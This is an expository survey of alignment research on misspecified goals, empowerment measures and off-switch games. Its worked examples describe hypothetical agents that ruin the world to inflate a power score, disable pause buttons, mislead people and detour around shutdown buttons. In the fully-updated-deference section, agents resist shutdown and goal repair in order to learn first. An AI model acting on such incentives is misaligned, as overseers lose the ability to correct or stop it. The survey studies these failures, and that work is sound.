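Harms keeps the list of values fixed because, if the measure used people's actual values, an AI could raise its score by making those values more random. To discourage brainwashing as well, Harms multiplies the gain in power by a number between 0 and 1 that falls as people's values move away from what they would have been without the AI's influence. From the start, Harms called this penalty too restrictive, since it would also penalise an AI for discussing the history of philosophy.

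In 2025 Harms reported a much worse flaw. Suppose a powerful AI can see people's real values as well as the values their words express. The measure uses v to score outcomes. It adds the score of outcomes in which people's words express v but their real values are something else, then subtracts the score of outcomes in which their words match their real values. The AI can therefore raise the total by making outcomes terrible when people's words match their real values.

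| The AI's policy | Added term | Subtracted term | Power by Harms's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do what people say | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Do what people say if they misspeak, and ruin the world if they mean it | 100 | −100 | 200 |

The figures use assumed values of 100 for getting what one asked for, 0 on average for getting what a random other person asked for, and −100 for a ruined world. People usually mean what they say, so the policy with the higher score would ruin the world almost immediately.

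Dropping the subtracted term removes that incentive but creates another. When people's words are unclear, the AI would do whatever suits most of the values on the list, so it might gather power if most of them favour that. Harms recommends discarding the formula except as a cautionary tale but still considers corrigibility a promising target.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, have no such subtraction. In their model, a goal is a set of states that a person might want to bring about. If the person would succeed with probability V_g when pursuing goal g, their power in bits is

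W = log₂ Σ V_g²

Someone who can bring about either of two outcomes for certain has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, can get any given outcome with probability ½. Squaring that gives ¼, so this person has log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities makes the robot prefer reliable options.

The robot forms no beliefs about what people want. It assumes that their goals could change at any time and samples uniformly from the set of possible goals. It does need a model of how people make decisions, including how often they make mistakes. People make more mistakes when choosing from longer menus, so the robot limits the number of options it offers, to about 19 in one typical case of the formula.

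In a small grid, a locked door separated a person from the cell they wanted to reach. A robot didn't know which cell that was. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside.

The measure also produces unwelcome behaviour. Heitzig and Potham report that such a robot might mislead people about one another if the truth would leave them less able to reach their goals. If the robot has a pause button and a destroy button, it will usually enable only the pause button, because it can't help anyone once destroyed. If it judges that it empowers people greatly, it may disable the pause button too. An agent that protects people's ability to pursue almost any goal can therefore obstruct the goal of switching it off.

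### Should one goal be able to veto a plan?

All these methods except non-obstruction add up effects across goals, and a sum can hide the complete loss of one of them. Suppose a set contains 100 equally weighted goals, and people can attain 50 points by each. A plan would raise 99 of them to 51 and reduce the staple goal to 0. The average rises from 50 to 50.49, so an agent that maximises the average adopts the plan. In general, if a goal with weight p loses L points, a plan still raises the average when the other goals gain more than

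pL / (1 − p)

points each on average. Here that is 0.51. The more goals the set contains, the less it takes to outweigh the ruin of any one.

Attainable utility preservation has a similar weakness, although it penalises gains as well as losses. If these 100 goals are its auxiliary rewards, the plan's changes add up to 99 + 50 = 149. Lowering every goal by two points would add up to 200, so the agent would prefer the plan that ruins the staples goal.

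Heitzig and Potham's method absolutely protects some of each person's power, but not any particular goal. To combine people's power, the robot calculates Σ V_g² for each person and keeps the sum of the reciprocals small. If Ann and Bob each have two certain options, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. Taking away one of Ann's options raises her term to 1, and no number of new options for Bob can bring the sum back down to 1. But if Ann has ten certain options, the robot can remove one by closing the staple factory and open two others, and her measured power rises from 3.32 bits to 3.46.

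A no-loss rule such as non-obstruction rejects the plan that ruins staples. Like ParetoUD, it needs no probabilities or common scale, but any goal on the list can block a plan. If the list includes the goal "this coil of wire stays in one piece", the agent can't make paperclips from that coil. Any irreversible action makes at least one goal unattainable, even if it is only the goal of never taking that action. A goal that people already achieve almost perfectly without the AI, such as keeping a valley free of machines, can also block a plan, because the AI can hardly improve on their results and could easily make them worse.

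The rule is somewhat more lenient if it considers what people *can* attain rather than what they get. An idle, intact factory leaves people able to have either many staples or few. But this doesn't solve the problem with the coil of wire.

One remedy is to tolerate small losses, as Turner does. The designer must then decide how many points count as small under each goal, which brings back the problem of a common scale. Another remedy is a rule between the average and the veto, such as adding up the square roots of what people can attain under each goal. That rule narrowly rejects the plan against staples, which scores 707.0, compared with 707.1 without it. The rule would accept the plan if the other 99 goals gained two points each instead of one.

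If a method averages over the goals, a perverse goal with a low weight has little effect, but so does an important goal that the designer has weighted too lightly. If each goal has a veto, the weights don't matter, and the result depends on which goals are in the set. A veto therefore suits a short list of goals that nobody would regret protecting, while an average suits a long list compiled with less care.

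The table below compares the main frameworks described so far. Armstrong notes that one can model value learning either as a probability distribution that evidence updates or as a series of agents with different values. The first row uses the probability distribution.

| Framework | Which goals it can express | Prior or weights | May the goal change? | What it assumes about the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
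| Dewey's value learner | A pool of utility functions chosen by the designer | The designer's rule for turning experience into evidence about goals | Beliefs about it change | It is in the pool |
| Goldstein's average | The present goal and listed future goals | Weights set by the designer | Yes | None; present and future goals both count |
| Assistance game | Every θ in a fixed set Θ | A prior that both players know | No | It is in Θ and the human knows it |
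| Inverse reward design | Weighted sums of given features | A prior over the weights, updated by the written reward | No | Some weights with positive probability come close to it |
| ParetoUD | Every θ the person could come to have | None | Yes | No single θ is correct, but the designer knows all the reachable ones |
| Non-obstruction | A chosen set S | None | Yes, within S | It is in S |
| Carey and Everitt's theorem | Every utility function under which the human stays vigilant | None | Yes | The human notices when shutdown would be better |
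| Attainable utility preservation | Auxiliary rewards, often random | Equal weights | Yes, by a later correction | It need not be in the set, but the ability to achieve it rises and falls with the others |
| Future tasks | Every state of the world, as a target | Uniform | Yes, once, after the present task | Reaching target states covers it |
| Harms's measure | Value functions over some part of the world | Fixed, with more weight on simpler ones | Yes, but the AI loses score for changing it | People's actions express it |
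| Heitzig and Potham's measure | Sets of states | Uniform | Yes, at any time | It is an event in the robot's model; the robot never guesses which |

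## What does an agent learn and do when the true goal is missing from its set?

Most of these frameworks assume that the set contains the true goal or something close to it. When it contains neither, the agent still keeps learning. It can become certain of a goal that nobody has, and overrule people because of it.

Under Bayes' rule, a goal with a prior of zero stays at zero. If something happens that had zero probability under every goal in the set, the update becomes zero divided by zero, which at least gives the agent a sign that its set is wrong. Designers usually remove this sign without meaning to, by modeling people as making random mistakes. Every choice then has some probability under every goal, so the agent can explain any choice as a mistake.

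### Where the probability goes instead

Suppose an agent watches a factory manager choose between two production plans each day, one of which makes more paperclips. She always picks the quieter plan because the neighbours have complained, and that plan happens to make more paperclips on two days in three. The agent's model doesn't include noise, and its set contains only two goals: she wants paperclips, or she doesn't care about them. The agent expects her to pick the plan with more paperclips 80% of the time if she wants them, allowing for mistakes, and 50% of the time if she doesn't care.

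Each day that she picks the plan with more paperclips multiplies the odds on the paperclip goal by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each day that she picks the other plan multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Three typical days therefore multiply the odds by 1.6 × 1.6 × 0.4 = 1.024. The odds grow slowly, but after 1,000 days they have typically reached about 2,700 to one, and the agent has strong reason to buy a faster, louder machine.

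This result depends on a coincidence. If the quieter plan made more paperclips on 66 days in 100, the odds would shrink by about an eighth every 100 days. The agent would become certain that the manager doesn't care about paperclips, which is true but gives it no reason to keep the factory quiet.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out the general rule, which *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) still treats as a central theorem for economists who study learning. Under certain conditions, nearly all the probability eventually goes to the hypotheses in the support whose predictions are closest to the truth. Closeness here means Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(y) is the true probability of an observation y, and Q(y) is its probability under the hypothesis, the divergence is

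D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

It is zero if Q matches P exactly and positive otherwise. It also determines how fast the evidence favours one goal over another. With logarithms to base ten, the odds of goal A over goal B after t observations are roughly

prior odds × 10^(t × [D(P‖Q_B) − D(P‖Q_A)])

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) uses the same percentages as the factory example and gets a divergence of 0.021 for the 80% hypothesis and 0.025 for the 50% one. The 80% hypothesis fits only slightly better, but that is enough for the agent to settle on it, because the difference counts again with every observation while the prior odds count only once. The agent grows steadily more certain that the manager will pick more paperclips 80% of the time, and the gap between that and the actual rate of 67% doesn't slow this down.

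*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) notes that the divergence is not symmetric. A hypothesis that gives zero probability to something that happens is infinitely far from the truth, while one that gives some probability to things that never happen is only finitely far from it. If the agent had also considered a goal under which the manager *always* picks more paperclips, a single day when the manager chose otherwise would have eliminated it. Vague goals that allow for plenty of error can therefore outlast more precise ones.

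A longer list of goals helps only if it includes a goal closer to the true one. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show that in infinite-dimensional models, too, the probability gathers near the points in the support that are closest to the truth.

Berk also showed that the agent may never settle on one goal. Suppose one goal predicts the paperclip plan on three days in four, another predicts it on one day in four, and the manager picks it half the time. Both goals are equally close to the truth, and each day's choice multiplies or divides the odds between them by 3. After 100 days, there is more than a one-in-three chance that one plan is at least ten choices ahead. A lead of ten gives odds of 59,049 to one in favor of a goal that is no closer to the truth than the other.

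### When the agent's actions shape the evidence

The factory agent's own decisions can change the evidence it sees. If it installs faster, louder machines, the plan with more paperclips may be the quieter one on only one day in three, and the evidence then favours "doesn't care about paperclips". If the agent responds by reinstalling the old machines, the evidence for paperclips returns.

*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) adapts Berk's result to such cases. The agent's probability concentrates on hypotheses that fit almost as well as the best one available, given the mix of actions it has taken so far. Economists call a steady state of this process a Berk–Nash equilibrium, which Esponda and Pouzo introduced in 2016. In this equilibrium, the agent's action is best given its beliefs, and its beliefs fit the evidence produced by that action as closely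 as the available hypotheses allow.

*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) examines how an agent can settle on a wrong belief even when the truth is in its set. Suppose an agent must clean the workshop for at least one hour a day. Operators' approval averages 10 + 2x points when it cleans for x hours, and the agent loses one point for each hour. If it believes approval averages 12 whatever it does, it will clean for only one hour and see an average of 12, as it expected. Even if the correct formula is in its set, cleaning for one hour a day produces no evidence that separates that formula from its current belief, so an agent that never experiments can stay wrong indefinitely.

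### Orders that no goal can explain

The factory agent's wrong goal could explain everything the manager did. But a robot that takes orders may receive one that fits none of the goals in its set, and it then has to decide whether to obey.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied this with a robot that receives an order at each step and can carry out that action or another. Every action a has a list of features φ(a), and its reward is the weighted sum θ·φ(a). The human knows the weights θ, and the robot infers them from the orders. The human makes mistakes, ordering action a with a probability proportional to

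exp(θ·φ(a) / β)

where a larger β means more mistakes. The simulations had ten actions, ten features and β = 2. The computer drew the weights and features at random from a bell curve, and the robot's actions at one step didn't affect the next.

Milli and colleagues measured obedience, the probability that the robot follows the human's order, and the autonomy advantage, the extra reward it expects to earn compared with always obeying. If the robot has the right features and acts on the average of its beliefs about θ, its advantage is never negative, and is positive at some point if the human ever makes mistakes. As the robot learns, its advantage grows and its obedience falls, until it follows only the orders that are best. The robot can eventually gain a larger advantage when the human is error-prone, but it also learns more slowly from such a person.

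The simulations used a simpler robot that ignores the prior and acts on the weights that make the human's orders so far most probable. If this robot misjudges how error-prone the human is, its actions don't change, because the misjudgment only rescales all the weights. The same misjudgment can change what the fully Bayesian robot does.

Getting the features wrong has more serious effects, and they depend on the direction of the error.

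| The robot's features | Obedience | Autonomy advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Some irrelevant extras | Higher than with the right features | Positive, and eventually as large as possible |
| Some missing | Lower than it should be | Can be negative, so the robot would do better to obey |

Obedience is low because, as a lemma in the paper shows, a robot that acts on estimated weights can follow an order only if some set of weights makes that order the best choice. Suppose Alice can stay at three hotels, and the robot considers only comfort and breakfast. The first hotel scores 1 on both, the second 0 and the third −1. Alice orders the robot to choose the second because it is near her sister. If the weights favour comfort and breakfast, the first hotel is best, and if they count against both, the third is. No weights make the second hotel the single best choice, so the robot overrules her however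 often she repeats the order.

The fewer features the robot has, the more often this happens. With one feature, only two of ten actions can be best, the one with the highest value of that feature and the one with the lowest. With nine or more features and random values, any of the ten can be best. Milli and colleagues therefore advise giving the robot too many features rather than too few. The lemma applies to every order, including an order to shut down.

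The same lemma provides a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it infers weights from that order alone and checks whether those weights would have led it to the ordered action. If the robot has all the features, the orders should nearly always pass this check. If too many fail, the robot keeps obeying from then on. Otherwise, it starts acting on its own estimate. In the simulations, this robot earned more than one without the test when features were missing, and just as much when none were.

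The test catches a set of goals that is obviously too limited, but it misses a wrong set that explains each order separately. With ten actions and nine of the ten features, some set of weights can still explain each order, so the robot passes although a feature is missing. The factory agent would also pass, because with two plans a day, either a liking or a dislike for paperclips explains any single choice. Later robots instead estimate their confidence as they go.

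### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

When an agent's goal leaves something out, the damage depends on how far the agent pursues that goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L attributes that a human cares about. More of each is better, but limited resources force tradeoffs between them. A robot is given a goal that includes only some of these attributes, and it keeps changing the world to better satisfy that goal.

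One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers find the last two hard to measure, so the system optimises only revenue and engagement. Suppose the site starts with 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement and 7 for each of the others, a total of 16. Moving resources towards revenue and engagement first raises the total, to 20 when all four are at 5, so early results would suggest that the system was working well. The total then falls to 14.1 as revenue and engagement rise to 7.1 each and the other two drop to zero.

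Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute its goal doesn't mention will be at its minimum. How bad that is depends on how low the minimum is and on the human's preferences. Their main theorem covers worlds in which pushing any attribute far enough leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. However low a level of utility we choose in such a world, optimising an incomplete goal will push utility to that level or below if at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the goal mentions, as long as it leaves out at least one.

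The condition on preferences matters. Suppose every paperclip uses up one unit of clean air. If the operators always value a paperclip at 3 and a unit of air at 1, a robot that ignores air makes them better off by 2 with each paperclip. But if paperclips have diminishing returns, and air is worth at least as much when it is scarce, each new paperclip eventually makes the operators worse off, and the robot still keeps producing them.

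Letting the human edit the goal while the robot is running does not by itself guarantee any benefit. In an extended version of the model, the human can install a new goal or switch the robot off at regular intervals. But before the first edit, the robot could sacrifice a huge amount of an attribute the goal doesn't mention for a tiny gain in one it does. In that worst case, the human's best option is to switch the robot off immediately, which gains nothing.

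Edits help if the robot takes no more from the unmentioned attributes than it needs. The human should then mention the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the utility that one more unit of resource would add. At the start of the recommendation example, the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the other two, so the designers were right to mention revenue and engagement. That choice stops being right when all four attributes reach 5, and a designer who checks often enough can stop the system at that point. If the robot can also hold every unmentioned attribute constant, repeated edits lead to the best possible state.

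These guarantees hold only if the robot changes the world little between edits and doesn't obstruct them. The human also has to see all the attributes and know how much each one matters, even those that are too hard to specify for the robot. The model also assumes that resources taken from one attribute can always be moved back, so it leaves out irreversible losses. That assumption may be reasonable for the diversity of a news feed, but it is wrong for Staples United, which no later edit can bring back. Frequent edits are therefore not a full substitute for giving future goals some weight beforehand.

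### Is a nearly right goal good enough?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only goals that ignore an attribute entirely. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) examines when maximising a substitute goal is harmful. Neth objects that a goal can also respond to every attribute and still be simpler than what people want. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) found in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that such goals can also be disastrous.

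In one of their examples, an agent runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. It can serve a few excellent meals or many poor ones. They prove that every state in which no attribute can rise without another falling is optimal under some goal that rewards all the right attributes. An agent with such a goal can therefore still make the wrong trade-off, such as serving as many meals as possible to completely dissatisfied customers, even though its goal rewards satisfaction.

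They also examine goals that agree with people's values almost everywhere. An agent controls two railway switches, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value by the agent's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

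The goal is wrong about one setting in four, and the agent chooses that setting. Twenty switches would have more than a million settings, and a goal could be right about all but one of them and still lead the agent to choose a crash. If people consider no state perfect, a test that tolerates even one error will pass some goal like this. If the world is described by continuous quantities, such a goal exists no matter how strict the tolerances are.

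The divergence in Berk's theorem is an average over what the agent observes, so a wrong value for a crash that nobody ever chooses barely affects it. The goal whose predictions are closest to the truth can therefore be very far from the true goal once the agent looks for the highest score.

Cross and colleagues prove that disastrous goals exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. They think a goal with one narrow spike at the worst possible state is rather unnatural, and they expect the most natural of the goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating how likely a disaster is would require a probability distribution over the goals that training produces.

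Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make stronger assumptions and reach a conclusion about expected outcomes. They study fixed goals that score only outcomes, and measure in bits how much information a goal carries about what the designer wants. Under their conditions, a highly capable agent needs an impractically large number of bits to be safe, while a less capable one doesn't. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal. They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount averts catastrophe and still gives valuable results. This agrees with the recommendation example, in which pursuing the incomplete goal was beneficial for a while.

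### The right goals and the wrong model of the person

An agent whose set includes the true goal can still learn the wrong one if it misunderstands how people choose. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger pack concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

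This kind of error can make an agent learn the opposite of the true goal, even when the true goal is in its set. Suppose someone who dislikes lava can walk home across three patches of it or four, and takes the route with three. A robot starts with equal probabilities that the person likes lava, so each patch scores 1 point, or dislikes it, so each scores −1. It assumes that the probability of a route is proportional to e raised to its score. If it has the two options right, it then assigns a 73% probability to the person disliking lava. If it wrongly assumes that the options were one, two or three patches, it assigns an 88% probability to the person liking lava, and 99.8% after three such walks.

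Freedman and colleagues tested random errors of this type on four simulated grids containing lava and a goal square. They measured regret, which is how much less reward the robot earned than it would have if it had known the person's real options. Regret is negative when the error happened to help.

| Could the person give the best demonstration? | The options the robot assumed | Average regret |
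|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some real ones missing | 0.04 |
| Yes | Some false ones added | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing and some added | −0.001 |
| No | Some false ones added | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing and some added | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row. The top two rows are symmetric because swapping the real set with the assumed one turns any loss into an equal gain, provided the person would choose the same demonstration from either set. When both versions are equally likely, the expected regret is therefore exactly zero.

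The bottom row contains the reversals, with a regret of 24.7 in the worst case. The person's choice there can be the worst option in the robot's assumed set, as with the three patches of lava. If the robot had also known about the route with four patches, the route with three would not have looked like the worst choice. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err towards a large set of assumed options, much as Milli and colleagues advise including too many features rather than too few. But a large set isn't always safe. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed one extra route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, which led to a regret of 0.67.

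More recent work finds the same problem in standard ways of training AI. A common method learns a reward from people's choices between short pieces of behaviour, and assumes that people judge only what happens in each piece. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that people also consider where each piece will lead. For example, someone may choose vegetables over ice cream for their health rather than the taste. If people choose this way and the method compares single steps, it learns how promising each state is rather than how rewarding it is.

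Suppose an agent earns 100 points for each prize, loses 1 point per step in the queue for it, and must wait about 100 steps after each prize before it can queue again. Collecting prizes earns about 0.97 points per step. Suppose also that the learned reward gives the agent 5 points per step in the queue, because people like to see it there. Under the learned reward, staying in the queue forever earns 5 points per step, while collecting prizes earns about 1.03. The agent therefore never leaves the queue, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

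More demonstrations may not correct such errors. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) observes that demonstrations alone can't show whether someone doesn't value a feature or wasn't paying attention to it. For example, a person who carries coffee over a laptop may not mind the risk, or may not have noticed the laptop. A better model of the person helps. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the learned reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) looks for the exact conditions under which such errors do no harm.

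Sometimes there may be no true goal to put in the set. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe a supervisor who wants an agent to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but has mixed up which switch does what. Every reward function that looks right to the supervisor makes the agent press the wrong switch. This happens because rewards in their model depend on the action and the state in which the agent takes it, and the agent cannot act again after pressing a switch. A goal stated as an outcome, such as "end up in the safe state", would avoid this problem. But Marklund and colleagues consider that kind of goal the most dangerous to give a highly capable agent.

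## Do shutdown and correction still work when the goal model is wrong?

Operators need an off-switch most when an agent has learned the wrong goal. But in the off-switch game, the agent's reason to leave the switch alone comes from the same set of goals that may be wrong. The off-switch theorem implies that the agent gains nothing by waiting for the human if every goal in the set favours the action.

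Suppose an agent wants to buy a fast, loud machine for a paperclip factory. It considers three goals equally likely, and the machine is worth 10, 20 or 30 points depending on which goal is right. Buying the machine at once is worth 20 points on average. Asking first is also worth 20, because the agent expects a yes whichever goal is right. If the delay from asking reduces that value by a tenth of a point, the agent buys without asking.

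Suppose the designer adds a fourth goal, keeping the neighbourhood quiet, which has probability p and under which the machine is worth −1,000. Asking then avoids an expected loss of 1,000p, so asking is worthwhile whenever p is above one in ten thousand. The noise bothers the neighbours just as much if the designer doesn't think of it, but then the agent doesn't ask.

An agent with the first three goals may avoid asking even when asking carries no penalty. If the operators press the switch by mistake 5% of the time, the agent expects to lose 5% of 20, or one point, by leaving the switch in working order. It would therefore give up as much as one point to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, for an agent certain of a single goal, waiting is optimal only if the human never makes a mistake. The same proof works for any set of goals that all favour the action. If the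 operators press the switch, such an agent can only conclude that they have made a mistake.

Sometimes that conclusion is correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off-switch. They also derive a formula for the middle ground, in which the agent's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

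Δ = σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here Δ is the benefit of waiting, r measures how quickly the human becomes more likely to approve as the action gets better, and c is the probability that the human overrules the agent's best guess. A bell curve always gives some probability to the action being bad, but as the agent learns, σ² shrinks and so does the first term. If μ is 10 and the human would overrule the agent 12% of the time, an agent with no uncertainty left expects to lose 1.2 points by waiting.

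### What a sign error does to the off-switch

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) worked out what happens when a programming error makes the set of goals wrong. In the basic example, the human's reward depends on a number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only the human knows θ. The agent can take a risky path worth 2 − 52θ or a safe path worth 1. The human first recommends a path, and the agent treats the recommendation as evidence about θ.

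With probability 0.1, the programmers have made a sign error, and the agent believes the risky path is worth 2 + 52θ.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the risky path | 2 | −50 |
| Its value according to the faulty agent | 2 | 54 |
| Value of the safe path | 1 | 1 |

The faulty agent takes the risky path whatever the human recommends, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. In the 5% of cases where the agent is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which lowers the human's expected payoff by 2.5. The other cases add at most 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.45, so that payoff is at most −1.05.

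The losses occur exactly when the true reward is outside the set of rewards the agent considers. When θ is 0, the risky path's true value is 2, which the faulty agent considers, so the error does no harm. When θ is 1, the path's true value is −50, but the agent considers only 2 and 54. If the designers had also allowed θ to be −1, the faulty formula would have given 2 − 52 = −50 for that case, and the set would have contained the true value despite the sign error. Carey's agents assume that the human gives the best recommendation at least 99% of the time, so a prior of 0.3% on θ = −1 would be enough to make the faulty agent follow a recommendation to take the safe path.

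Carey next adds an off-button partway along the risky path. The human can order a shutdown there, which would be worth 0, but the faulty agent ignores the order because it still expects 2 or 54 from carrying on. The human's best result remains −1.05.

Hard-coding the agent to obey a shutdown order solves the problem. The human can always recommend the safe path and then shut down any agent that takes the risky one. This strategy yields 1 with a working agent and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. If the human instead recommends the risky path when θ is 0, the expected value rises to 1.45.

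The hard-coded button stops working once the agent finds a way around it. The faulty agent expects people to order a shutdown by mistake now and then, so it takes a detour, which brings back the loss of 50. A generous reward for shutting down makes a working agent shut down too, and the human gets nothing. Compensating the agent for exactly what it would lose works if the detour leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if the detour brings a small gain, such as reusing the button's parts.

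The probability of 0.1 is illustrative. If the probability of a sign error is f, the human's best result without a working button is 1.5 − 25.5f, which is positive when f is below about 5.9%. A designer who believes f is below that threshold could do without the button in this game, but not if the loss were 5,000 instead of 50.

The fault can also lie outside the reward. Carey describes an agent that mistakes two actions, one good and one bad, for a single action. It watches the human choose the good one repeatedly and records that it predicted every choice correctly. It would therefore pass the test for missing features that Milli and colleagues proposed, start acting for itself, and perform the bad action every time, so it would never shut down if shutting down were the good action.

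None of this contradicts the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the agent's beliefs about the human's reward are correct given the evidence. Carey argues that meeting this assumption would require an agent that is uncertain about everything that could matter and whose approximations contain no serious bugs. Operators want an off-switch for cases where the designers have failed to build such an agent. Carey therefore proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The agent should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the agent's reward, prior and list of actions are wrong. Carey thinks designers could describe such an agent within the assistance-game framework, but does not construct one.

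### Why defer if the agent can learn first?

The faulty agent was certain that the risky path was better. A wider set of goals would make it uncertain, which can lead an agent to defer. But Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an encyclopedia article presenting an argument by Yudkowsky, points out that an uncertain agent may prefer to resolve its uncertainty itself.

The article describes a hypothetical agent with three candidate goals, which we can call paperclips, staples and thumbtacks, each with a probability of one third. The agent has begun making paperclips when it sees its programmers heading for the off-switch. It concludes that paperclips are wrong, which leaves staples and thumbtacks at 50% each. Suppose that the agent can score 100 on a goal if it pursues nothing else, and that people would score 60 on the right goal if the agent shut down and left them to pursue it.

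| Option | Score if staples are right | Score if thumbtacks are right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on with paperclips | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to staples | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Switch to thumbtacks | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Make half of each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shut down | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, study people, then act | 95 | 95 | 95 |

If the agent has only the first five options, it shuts down. In general, it does so when

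½U₂(m) + ½U₃(m) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃)

where U₂ and U₃ are the staple and thumbtack goals, m is the agent's best compromise between them, and v₂ and v₃ are the outcomes that people would bring about if staples or thumbtacks were right. People can be much less effective than the agent and still meet this condition. With 100 equally likely goals instead of two, guessing or dividing the effort equally would be worth only 1 point, so people would merely have to score more than 1. A large set of goals is an advantage here.

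The sixth option removes that advantage. An agent that can find out which goal is right will shut down only if people would do better than 95. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted the same weakness in their original model, where the agent learns about the goal only from the human's decision about the switch. They wrote that if the agent has other sources of information, it may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it can and then decide.

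If the agent learns the right goal, its operators may have little to object to. But if the set of goals it considers leaves out the right one, it studies them and becomes confident in a wrong goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. While it doesn't know the colour, it has some reason to let people switch it off, because whatever they make of the universe will probably contain a lot of that colour. Once it asks them and they answer "red", it no longer has any reason to defer. No answer could have taught it that people don't want paperclips, because it was uncertain only about the colour.

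Arbital adds that a sufficiently intelligent agent wouldn't wait for the evidence before resisting. Let T be the goal it would have after learning everything it could, with any remaining doubts averaged into a frozen mixture. If the agent can predict that it would pursue T without letting anyone interfere, it already has the same reasons to resist shutdown as an agent given T from the start.

This also applies to attempts to repair the set. Suppose the operators discover that staples are missing and try to add them. The repair would change what the agent eventually learns to pursue, so the agent has the same incentive to prevent it as it would have to prevent a change to a fixed goal. Operators who plan to start with a rough set of goals and extend it later therefore can't rely on the agent's uncertainty to make it accept the extension.

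A designer would struggle to make an agent defer to people while convincing it that it can't learn anything more by watching them. The agent defers only if it believes that people will pursue the right goal, and in that case their behaviour must reveal something about what the goal is. The exception is behaviour that serves every goal the agent still considers possible equally well, but then the agent could probably serve all those goals better itself. And if people's behaviour has no connection with the right goal, the agent has no reason to defer to them.

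An Arbital article suggests looking for an agent that believes that its own reasoning about its goal will go wrong whatever evidence it considers, and that people would do better. The article compares this to Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. Some decision theories can represent the man's situation, but the article leaves open whether any of them would yield reasoning that designers could use.

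### How defenders of assistance games reply

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, made three objections in a short exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published.

The first was about whether anyone knows how to build such agents. The post had said that nobody knows how to give a modern AI system this kind of uncertainty about its goal. Russell replied that this is true only of systems based on deep learning, and that even some of the famous ones, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, are partly old-fashioned search programs. Laidlaw and colleagues have since strengthened this reply with a house-building assistant that combined a neural network with search in a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. They also argue that assistance games could remove the incentive to deceive people that training on human approval creates. But the true goal in their game was always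 one of the listed houses, so their success doesn't answer the objection about missing goals.

Russell's second objection was that having an agent learn human values is real progress over writing them down. He compared it to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing an algorithm and proving it correct does more than move the problem elsewhere. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he answered that if the rule leads the agent to a goal people don't want, it doesn't help that the agent learned that goal from people. The comparison with square roots depends on the proof, and nobody has proved that a rule for learning values is correct.

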